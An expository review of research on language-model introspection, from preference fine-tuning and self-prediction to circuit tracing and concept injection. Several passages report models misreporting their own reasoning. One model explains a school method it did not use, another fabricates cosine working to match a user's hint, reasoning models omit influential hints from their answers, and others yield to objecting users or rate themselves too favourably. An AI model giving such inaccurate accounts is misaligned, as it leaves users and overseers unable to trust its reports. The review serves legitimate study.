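| Condo A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 72 − 20 + 1 + 30 − 42 = 41 |
| Condo B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 32 − 20 + 9 + 30 − 28 = 23 |

Macbeth chooses condo A. The training example would describe the two condos in ordinary units, such as square feet, and give the answer "A", but would not include the weights or the scores. The models trained on 50 such choices for each character, or 5,000 in all.

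The researchers then had to find out what the models had learned, which might differ from the weights behind the training data. They had each model make 50 new choices for every character, each in a separate prompt, and fitted a logistic regression to the results. This method assumes that the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅))

where each d is the amount by which A exceeds B on an attribute, and each b is a weight to be found. If the sum in brackets is zero, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the sum grows. In the example, A exceeds B by 0.5 on floor area and 0.2 on walkability and falls short by 0.8 on light. Choosing A is slight evidence that floor area counts for a lot with Macbeth, or light for little. The regression looks for the five weights that best account for all 50 choices together. These learned weights correlated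 with the original ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

The researchers showed each model another pair of options and asked it to report only the weight it had placed on each attribute, from −100 to 100, without its decision. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have inferred their weights from earlier choices, because the prompt contained none.

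Good guesses about what people like might have helped the models a little, but they cannot explain the result. If some of the models' ordinary preference for high ceilings survived the fine-tuning, it could have affected both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original models, whose answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' learned weights at only .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini.

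In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models further on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlation rose to .74 and .75, close to the .80 that Plunkett and colleagues give as the best result for people. Since the weights were random, reports about Macbeth contain no information about Thor, and this training could only have helped the models express what they had already learned about him. Some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. A person who hates high ceilings might still give a positive number when asked how heavily they weighted ceiling height, and the examples showed that a dislike takes a minus sign.

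The third experiment used 100 new characters for whom the models had no special training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models relied on their native preferences, meaning what they already assumed such a character would like. Training on reports about the old characters raised the correlation for the new ones from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o, and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. So the training also improved reports of preferences that fine-tuning had not put there. But these preferences were not random, and anyone who knows what people look for in a cereal could guess some of them, so the .46 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the .54.

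The characters' names may also have made the task easier, as "City 50337" may have done for Treutlein and colleagues. A model could store "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth, separately from whatever makes it choose low ones. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open, writing that fine-tuning may have disposed the model to give accurate reports as a side effect, without the model introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the experiment with strong controls against guessing from the prompt but share this reservation.

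### Right pattern, wrong numbers

To see what we can learn about a report from a high correlation, suppose that the model chooses condos by exactly the weights in the example but reports different weights.

| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Light | Quiet | Walkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 80 | −40 | 10 | 60 | −70 |
| Reported weight | 50 | −20 | 30 | 40 | −60 |
| Error | −30 | +20 | +20 | −20 | +10 |

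Every reported number is wrong. To find the correlation, we first subtract the average from each row, which happens to be 8 in both. The learned weights become 72, −48, 2, 52 and −78, and the reported ones 42, −28, 22, 32 and −68. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 11,380. The squares of the first row add up to 16,280 and those of the second to 8,680, so

r = 11,380 / √(16,280 × 8,680) ≈ 0.96

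Correlation measures whether the numbers rise and fall together, and ignores their overall size. This is partly reasonable, because halving all of Macbeth's weights would not change which condo scores higher. But the report also triples the importance of light, and errors of that kind do change choices. By the reported weights, condo A scores 45 − 10 + 3 + 20 − 36 = 22 and condo B scores 20 − 10 + 27 + 20 − 24 = 33. Someone who trusted the report would expect the model to choose B, but it would choose A.

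We can estimate how often this would happen by treating each set of weights as an arrow in five dimensions. If the condos vary at random, the share of choices on which the two sets disagree is roughly the angle between the arrows divided by 180 degrees. Here the angle is about 17 degrees, so the report would mispredict about one choice in eleven. The same calculation applies to the experimental results if the weights average out near zero. A correlation of .54 then corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, and a report with that correlation would correctly predict about two choices in three. With a correlation of .75, it would correctly predict a little over three in four, compared with half for guessing.

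Correlation also ignores any constant that a report adds to every weight. If the model reported 75, 15, 40, 65 and 0, the correlation with the learned weights would be a perfect 1, because each number is half the true one plus 35. Yet the report would wrongly imply that Macbeth dislikes nothing. Plunkett and colleagues compared all 500 weights at once, which would expose such a shift if it affected only some of the characters. On the other hand, 50 choices are few for estimating five weights, and errors in the estimates would have lowered the correlation even for a model that reported perfectly.

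### Skill first, accurate report later

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, so Plunkett and colleagues could not look inside the network for the source of the reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) moved the experiment to Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained adapters on the choices of 100 characters and never on reports. They saved copies of the adapter during training and tested how well the model chose and how well it described its choices.

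The decision score is the correlation between the weights behind the training data and those that the model's choices reveal. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights that the choices reveal and those that the model reports. For the largest model, with 32 billion weights, the two scores improved at very different times:

| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
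| Decision score | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the first of these points, the model had seen roughly 320 choices per character and was already good at choosing for them, but its reports were poor. Over the next 2,000 steps, its choices improved a little and its reports improved greatly, though it was still trained only on choices. Karmiloff-Smith's theory of representational redescription also places success before an accurate account of it. The result shows that ordinary training on a task can keep changing a network in important ways after it has mostly mastered the task.

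Before training, models larger than the smallest Qwen3 were already somewhat faithful, probably because their choices and their reports both followed common sense. Training then gave the characters random tastes, and the models' choices changed before their reports did, so the two no longer matched. All five sizes of Qwen3 that were compared learned to choose well, but only the largest began to recover the faithfulness it had lost. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up with negative scores, meaning that their reports tended to be the reverse of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

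The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings, and the 0.83 came from the one with the highest average of decision score and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. This is a sensible way to get a faithful model to study, but it does not show how often faithful reports appear. The delay also does not occur in every model. In the two Gemma-4 models from Google, faithfulness either rose together with the decision score or stayed low. The larger model sometimes became faithful, and the smaller never did.

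In a single run where Qwen3 could reason in writing before it answered, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, without the early collapse. So the network seems to have contained the information needed for better reports even when the model's immediate reports were poor.

### Where the preferences are

To find out what had changed between the two copies, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from the model's 64 layers one after another, starting from the first and leaving the earlier pieces off. At each stage, they measured how well the choices and the reports still matched the original weights. They then did the same from the last layer downwards. The layer at which a score has dropped halfway roughly locates the information that score depends on. These halfway points came five or six layers earlier in the faithful copy than in the unfaithful one.

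They hypothesize that a language model already has machinery for turning stored information about something into words or numbers, and that this machinery works at a certain depth in the network. Within a single prediction, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If the adapter adds Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings after that depth, the dislike can still affect the final choice between "A" and "B", but the machinery that would report it has already run. If the adapter adds the dislike earlier, it can affect both the choice and the report. This might also explain why written reasoning helped, since whatever the late layers contribute to the text goes back in at the first layer when the model processes that text. The hypothesis does not explain why training moves the preferences to earlier layers.

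It does make a prediction, which the researchers tested on the 14-billion-weight model. When the adapter covered all 40 layers, the model learned to choose well but never reported its preferences faithfully. The researchers trained it again with adapters in only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. With 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model had at most half as many places to store the preferences, but it still chose well and reported them much more faithfully.

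Atkinson and colleagues reversed the experiment, training only the later layers, to test whether a smaller adapter generalises better simply because it has less room to memorise. Faithfulness was around zero or negative in every case, so the position of the trainable layers mattered, not just their number.

Wang and colleagues had found something similar with the tasks from *Connecting the Dots*. When they put adapters in every layer of Gemma, it could hardly ever define its function or identify its city. It could often define the function when the only adapter was in an early layer, but not when it was in a late one. They attributed the failure with adapters in every layer to overfitting, meaning that the adapters had learned the training examples too specifically. The difference between early and late layers suggests that position mattered here too.

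### The same weights for choosing and reporting

If a faithful model uses the same stored preferences to choose and to report, the same parts of its adapter should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on a larger group of adapters. They froze the unfaithful and faithful copies of the 32-billion-weight model, then used identical data to train a very small extra adapter on top of each for one new character. They kept only the 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported faithfully.

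The researchers estimated how much each part of every small adapter contributed to the model's choices. They increased the adapter from zero to full strength in seven steps and calculated, at each step, how sensitive the answer was to each part. They did the same for the model's reports, then compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are in proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. This "attribution similarity" averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

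The two groups also differed in which layer contributed most to their choices. In the faithful models, layer 38 contributed most to both choices and reports. In the unfaithful models, it still contributed most to reports, but layer 49 contributed most to choices. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, with reporting done at the same depth in both groups and the unfaithful models' preferences entering too late to be reported.

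These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task survived. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to preserve the same share of that effect. This is better evidence of grounding than any correlation between reports and choices, because it shows that reports and choices both depend on some of the same weights. The measure doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it could in principle apply to reports that nobody can check.

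Attribution similarity cannot yet reliably show whether an individual model's reports are faithful, because the scores of the faithful and unfaithful adapters overlap considerably. Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. A faithful adapter with a low score might be what they call a correct confabulator, whose reports are accurate but come from some other mechanism. The gap between the two groups might also partly reflect longer training, since every faithful adapter was on the copy trained for 3,000 steps and every unfaithful one was on the copy trained for 1,000. A comparison of the 100 characters within the 1,000-step copy avoids this problem. Characters with higher attribution similarity tended to get more faithful reports, but the correlation was only about 0.20, and the data barely ruled out zero.

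The rules in these experiments were also simple in form. Each was a weighted sum of five named quantities, and the question supplied the names, so the model only had to fill in five numbers. Many real preferences don't fit this form. Someone might care about quiet only when a condo is close to a main road, and no fixed weight on quiet can express that. To report such a preference, a model would have to find the form of the rule as well as the numbers. Neither Plunkett and colleagues nor Atkinson and colleagues asked a model to do this.

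## Does a model know its own rules better than an outsider could?

Common sense cannot explain how GPT-4o reported the random tastes in condos it was tuned to give Macbeth, since the model could not guess them before tuning. But most of a language model's habits are less unusual, and a model could describe them accurately without special knowledge of itself. It might guess from common sense or repeat what people write about AI assistants. It might also be so similar to other models that the same description fits them all.

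Researchers look for privileged access, a system's ability to learn something about itself better than an outsider could from the same behavioural evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching what you do, while other people have to go by your behaviour. To show privileged access, an experiment must compare the system's report about itself with an outsider's, even if the system's report is accurate.

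### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists first made this comparison with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using general theories about why people choose things. Observers have the same theories, so they should give much the same explanations as the people who made the choices, and Nisbett and Wilson found that they did.

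People will even explain choices they did not make. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes choice-blindness experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes shows them the other face as if they had picked it, and they explain why they prefer it.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied decisions much like Macbeth's, such as which home to rent. Across five studies, participants made choices and then reported how they thought they had made them. The researchers compared these reports with a mathematical model of the choices. Accuracy varied a good deal but was often high, and it was higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

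This doesn't contradict the stocking study. Few people would think of a product's position as a reason for buying it, but most people know that size and price matter in a home. Unlike GPT-4o, the participants could also watch themselves choose before they reported, so they may have learned something that an observer could have learned too.

### An outsider with the same training

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour. They then trained a different model, the outsider, on the same large set of facts about the first, and compared how well each predicted the first model's behaviour.

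The researchers asked the model how it would respond to a separate prompt. For example, they might ask what the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. The model had to answer without reasoning in writing. The researchers then gave it the prompt on its own to see what it did.

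Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples and tested them on datasets left out of the training.

| Model whose behaviour is to be predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

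Running the comparison in both directions matters because GPT-4o is the more capable model. If general ability decided the result, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. More training would probably not have helped GPT-4o, since its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples. The older GPT-3.5, however, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

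The self-trained models also gave probabilities fairly close to how often they would produce each answer, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, but the training example would give only "a". On one set of questions about animals, Llama's average error fell from 23 percentage points to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour. The outsider's error was 21.3 points.

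In a further check, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about what GPT-4o would do. On other prompts where this changed its answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing the old behaviour. Still, at least 43% of the predictions matched neither, so they followed the change only loosely.

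The advantage disappeared on other tasks. When models had to predict a property of a long answer, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common one. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Of all these tasks, this one comes closest to testing knowledge of a lasting disposition, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did, with 76.5% accuracy against 74.5%. The training also did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

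### Would a close relative do as well?

Suppose Anna and her twin order the same dish at almost every restaurant. The twin may predict Anna's next order better than a stranger who has studied thousands of them, just by thinking about what she would like herself, even though she has no access to Anna's mind. So if Anna predicts her own orders no better than her twin does, the fact that she beats the stranger shows little about what she knows of herself.

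Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to Binder and colleagues, who used quite different models as the outsiders. Song and colleagues compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. They did not train the models to predict themselves.

They measured what each model knew about grammar in two ways. The direct measure used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that only one is grammatical, and compared the probabilities the model gave them:

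direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

A model that gives the first sentence 20 times the probability of the second has a direct preference of about 3. For the other measure, the researchers asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" in the same way. They then calculated how well each model's answers correlated with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. A second experiment repeated this for choices between two possible next words.

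Song and colleagues reasoned that if a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than its similarity to other models would predict. They found no such effect. A model's answers matched its own directly measured preferences no better than those of a near-identical model. In the grammar experiment, the correlation was only about 0.03 lower with the preferences of unrelated models, and even with the model's own preferences it never exceeded 0.25. The models could evidently answer the questions, since they did better than chance.

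This control is useful, but it can miss real self-knowledge. Suppose a model's answers do come from its own probabilities, with enough random error to reduce the correlation to 0.5. If a sibling's probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.8, the model's answers will correlate with the sibling's probabilities at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For a less similar model, at 0.6, the figure will be 0.3. The model itself, with a similarity of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, falls on the same straight line. Adjusting for similarity therefore leaves no bonus for being the same model, even though the answers came from the model's own probabilities. The actual results don't look much like this case, because the answers fitted unrelated models almost as well. The answers probably reflected knowledge of English that all the models share.

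The wording of the questions may be the reason. A model can answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it has read about grammar, without considering which sentence it would be more likely to write. Similarly, a person who says "who did you see?" may know that a strict teacher would prefer "whom". So the experiment shows that such answers are a poor guide to a model's own linguistic habits, but it shows less about whether the model could report those habits when asked.

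The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Binder and colleagues found that models predicted themselves poorly before being trained to do so, and Song and colleagues tested only models without that training. In the check with Claude's answers, GPT-4o's predictions after 1,000 extra examples fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, although it had practised predicting the old. This partly answers the objection about similarity, since the two versions are closely related. A stronger test would use an outsider trained from a nearly identical model.

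### Is a causal link enough?

Some researchers think a model's self-report can count as introspective without being better than an outsider's account. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report.

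Comșa and Shanahan's definition excludes some of the reports a model gives about itself. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done. They conclude that the description imitated the way people talk about writing poems.

They accept a report about temperature. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a separate step then picks one at random. The temperature setting, T, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "large" a probability of 90% and "wistful" 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 99% and 1%, and a temperature of 2 to 75% and 25%. High temperatures therefore produce stranger text.

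Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and judged the temperature to be low. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and judged the temperature to be high. The temperature affected the judgement through its effect on the sentence.

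Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, and he correctly says that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, but he has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

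They also tested the temperature example on four newer models from OpenAI and Google. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when it asked for a factual one they reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, a model that had written a sentence was no better at judging its temperature than other models that read the sentence and a description of the prompt, and none did better than chance.

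These results weaken the example more than the definition. Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires an accurate report, so most of these reports would fail it. Temperature is also an awkward test case, because it is applied after the network has calculated its probabilities, and the network has no record of it. A model could still have had an advantage by noticing that a sentence contained words it would rarely choose, whereas another model has only its own probabilities to go by. The models seem not to have used this advantage. A better test would involve a state that leaves no trace in the text, such as one produced by concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a running model.

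The definitions serve different purposes. A causal link matters if we want to know whether a report is about the model's internal state. If we hope the report will save us the work of examining the model ourselves, it has to tell us something we could not learn as easily another way. Comșa and Shanahan can also point out that, on some theories, people learn about their own minds by the same methods they use on others. If Nisbett and Wilson were right about the stockings, much of what people call introspection would fail the stricter test.

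That test also depends on what the outsider may use. The engineer's read-out in the loan network was faithful and grounded, but it has no privileged access compared with an outsider who can open the network and divide the same two weights just as easily. An outsider who can only submit applications would need many of them to find the ratio. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about Macbeth. Anyone can estimate his weights by having the model make enough choices between condos, so the model has privileged access only compared with an observer limited to a single prompt.

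### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might have predicted its own behaviour through what they call self-simulation. To answer the question about "Near the summits of Mount", the network could first work out its continuation, "Fuji", in its earlier layers, and then find the second letter in later layers. This would explain why the models failed on film reviews and stories, which a network cannot compose within a single prediction. It might also explain the result for "Are you sure?", because the model would have to simulate its first answer, the user's challenge and then its second answer.

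This explanation implies that the model has a kind of privileged access, since Llama can run its own weights and GPT-4o cannot. Singh and colleagues accept this, but they deny that the model needs any representation of its own processing. Someone asked for the second letter of the French capital can think of Paris and answer "a" without thinking about her own thinking. Lindsey takes a similar view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and attributes the models' advantage to their access to their own learned abstractions. In his view, the results do not show that a model is aware of how it processes anything.

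Self-simulation would do badly on a test of whether a model can learn about itself with less computation than an outsider needs. A third party who can use the model can give it the prompt and read the answer, which takes no more computation than having the model predict it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks therefore have little practical use. Song and Lederman's group nevertheless cite Binder's experiment as evidence of privileged self-access, so they are presumably comparing the model with an outsider who cannot run it.

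Simulation has a more serious limit when it comes to stating rules, because it gives a verdict on only one case at a time. If the loan network could simulate itself, it could say that it would reject an applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4, but not that income must exceed one and a half times debt. To find that rule, it would have to simulate many applicants and look for the pattern, as the clerk did from outside. The English teacher was in the same position when she could only correct essays by ear.

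### Newer models

Later results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduced a set of tests called *Introspect-Bench* and found evidence that leading models, without special training, have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of an answer than from an explanation of the same answer by a model from another family. The advantage was 4.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 0.8 for Google's Gemma 3. A model could have this advantage without looking inward, because a model with an unusual belief about tax law will rely on it in its answers and mention it in its explanations, just as a person would.

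Direct comparisons with outsiders have been less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using claims about how a model's behaviour would change if its situation changed. The outsider did as well as the model itself in both directions. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but the model itself had an advantage in one comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. These are fairly small models, and GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in the original experiment either.

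In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including leading ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, about their tendencies rather than single answers. They used nine sets of behavioural tests and ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The model had to predict these rates, and the researchers calculated how well its predictions matched the differences between subjects.

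Models that saw only a description of the situation could hardly predict their own behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. The models' predictions improved when they saw the exact test questions, but predictions that were not about the model also improved.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
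|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The comparison with 0.35 puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared single sets of answers. These scored 0.27 against the model that gave them and 0.25 against other models, so the models seem to have described AI assistants in general. On questions about harmful behaviour, they also described themselves too favourably, predicting rates about 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general from a description alone.

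On the tests of how well models follow a company's policies while using tools, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model, so the models had something distinctive to predict about themselves. But those tests involve long interactions, and the models saw only the opening, so some of the failures in self-prediction may reflect poor forecasting instead of poor self-knowledge. On the tests that allowed a comparison, the leading models predicted their own behaviour no better than the smaller ones did, though the data don't rule out a small advantage.

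Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four newer models. Accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6% in Llama 3.3 70B, from 34.2% to 70.2% in Qwen3-30B, from 52.9% to 64.7% in Gemma-4-31B and from 62.2% to 71.4% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because these gains are measured against each model before training, they confirm that models can learn the task but not that they do it better than an outsider with the same training. The trained models' descriptions of their general tendencies barely improved, with the correlation in Llama going from 0.18 to 0.19.

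Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a model's next answer takes shape in its activations while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the report. How often the model gives in to users, by contrast, is a fact about many conversations, and they suspect no single prediction contains it. Their hypothesis can't be true of every disposition, because the preference for risk or caution that Wang and colleagues trained into Gemma left much the same trace in every prediction, and the model could describe it.

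## Do the reports come from the process they describe?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers had also traced the calculation inside the network and found that it did not use this method.

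### Carrying the one

Their method breaks a network's activity into a very large number of components, many of which respond to something people can recognise, and estimates which components drive which others. For 36 + 59, it showed two calculations running side by side. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and got a rough total near 92. The other found the exact last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

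The school method correctly predicts the model's answer whenever the model adds correctly, but the two methods would go wrong in different ways. If the rough calculation gave 85 for 32 + 47 instead of 79, the table would still supply a last digit of 9, and the model would answer 89, the nearest number to 85 that ends in 9. That answer is ten too high in a sum with nothing to carry, and the model's account of its method would not explain the error.

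The model did have a definite rule to describe. The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that are not obviously about arithmetic. In one, a reference to a journal founded around 1960, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A single component that causes the same step in such different texts is close to what Davies meant by tacit knowledge.

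According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training built the adding circuits because they helped predict the right digits, and it taught the model to explain sums by imitating people's explanations. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had complained that a network's knowledge was not available to the network itself. That still seems true here, although the network can now fluently describe a method it doesn't use. Other models also add in ways that schoolbooks don't describe. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix with a "Clock" algorithm.

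### What written reasoning leaves out

If Claude had written out the carrying before it answered, its account might have been true, because the answer could then have depended on the written steps. Reasoning models normally write out their working first, but a written step can itself come from a process the model doesn't report. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model has no direct way to calculate that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, but the true value is about 0.76. Tracing showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model's working led to the new number instead. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64,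 the model did the calculation it described, and a wrong suggestion from the user did not change the result.

Other researchers have looked for this on a larger scale without tracing circuits. They add a hint to a question, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that misleading cues could bias a model's written reasoning without appearing in it, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues found the same omission in reasoning models. These models can mention a hint in their written "thinking", in the answer the user gets, or in both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counted mentions in both places across 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer.

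| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the thinking in 88% of cases but in the answer in only 33%. The gap depends heavily on the model. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), hints appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's thinking texts and none of its answers, but in 99% of Qwen3.5-27B's thinking texts and 80% of its answers.

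The 88% probably overstates how often the thinking texts acknowledge the hint's influence, because the count relied on keywords. A model that writes "the hint says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chooses B because of the hint has mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence. The answers may omit hints simply because they are short and leave out most of the working, but the omission can mislead a reader whatever the reason. For example, a bank's letter might explain a refusal by the applicant's income and debt when the actual reason was a phone call from the branch manager. The letter could be right about both figures and still mislead the next applicant with the same income and debt, whose application would be decided without such a call.

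### Planting a concept

The researchers could check Claude's account of its addition only because they had traced the circuit, and nobody has done this for most of what a model does. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers create the internal state that the model has to report. Lindsey first published the method in 2025 and describes it in detail in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

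To get the pattern for "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average of its activations for the same request with other words. What remains is a list of numbers, v, that roughly represents what is particular to bread. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before that question until the end of the reply, he changed the activations h in one layer to

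h + strength × v

The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so someone who sees only the prompt cannot tell whether it happened. Another model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, affirm that there was an injected thought, and name the right concept. The affirmation had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model pushed towards "bread" might otherwise write "bread" and infer the injection from its own words.

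Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. The 20% success rate is therefore well above what guessing would produce, but it was measured at the layer (about two thirds of the way through the network) and injection strength that worked best. The model usually missed weak injections, and when the injection was too strong, it talked about the concept instead of reporting it. With "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean remained calm.

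An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because doing so let it mention the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

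Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report. The first is accuracy, and the second is grounding, in much the same sense as for the loan network. A model that describes itself as a transformer (the usual design for language models) is accurate, but its description is not grounded if it only repeats what it learned in training. The third, internality, requires that the state affect the report through the network's activations and not through text the model has already written. The fourth, metacognitive representation, requires that the model has registered something about its own state. If we ask a model what it is thinking about while pushing it towards the word "love", it may write "I am thinking about" because that is a normal way to start an answer, and then "love" because of the push, without having registered anything about its state. Lindsey asks a yes-or-no question because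 "yes" isn't part of the concept of bread, so the model has to take some further step to produce it. He says that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

He also ran an experiment that comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He gave Claude a sentence, made it reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. If he had injected "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word, and could then invent a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting "bread" only after the forced reply had no similar effect. So Claude's claim to have meant the word depended on an earlier internal state, but the reason it gave was a confabulation, like the reasons people give for preferring a face they did not choose. A single reply can contain both, and a reader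 cannot distinguish them by the wording.

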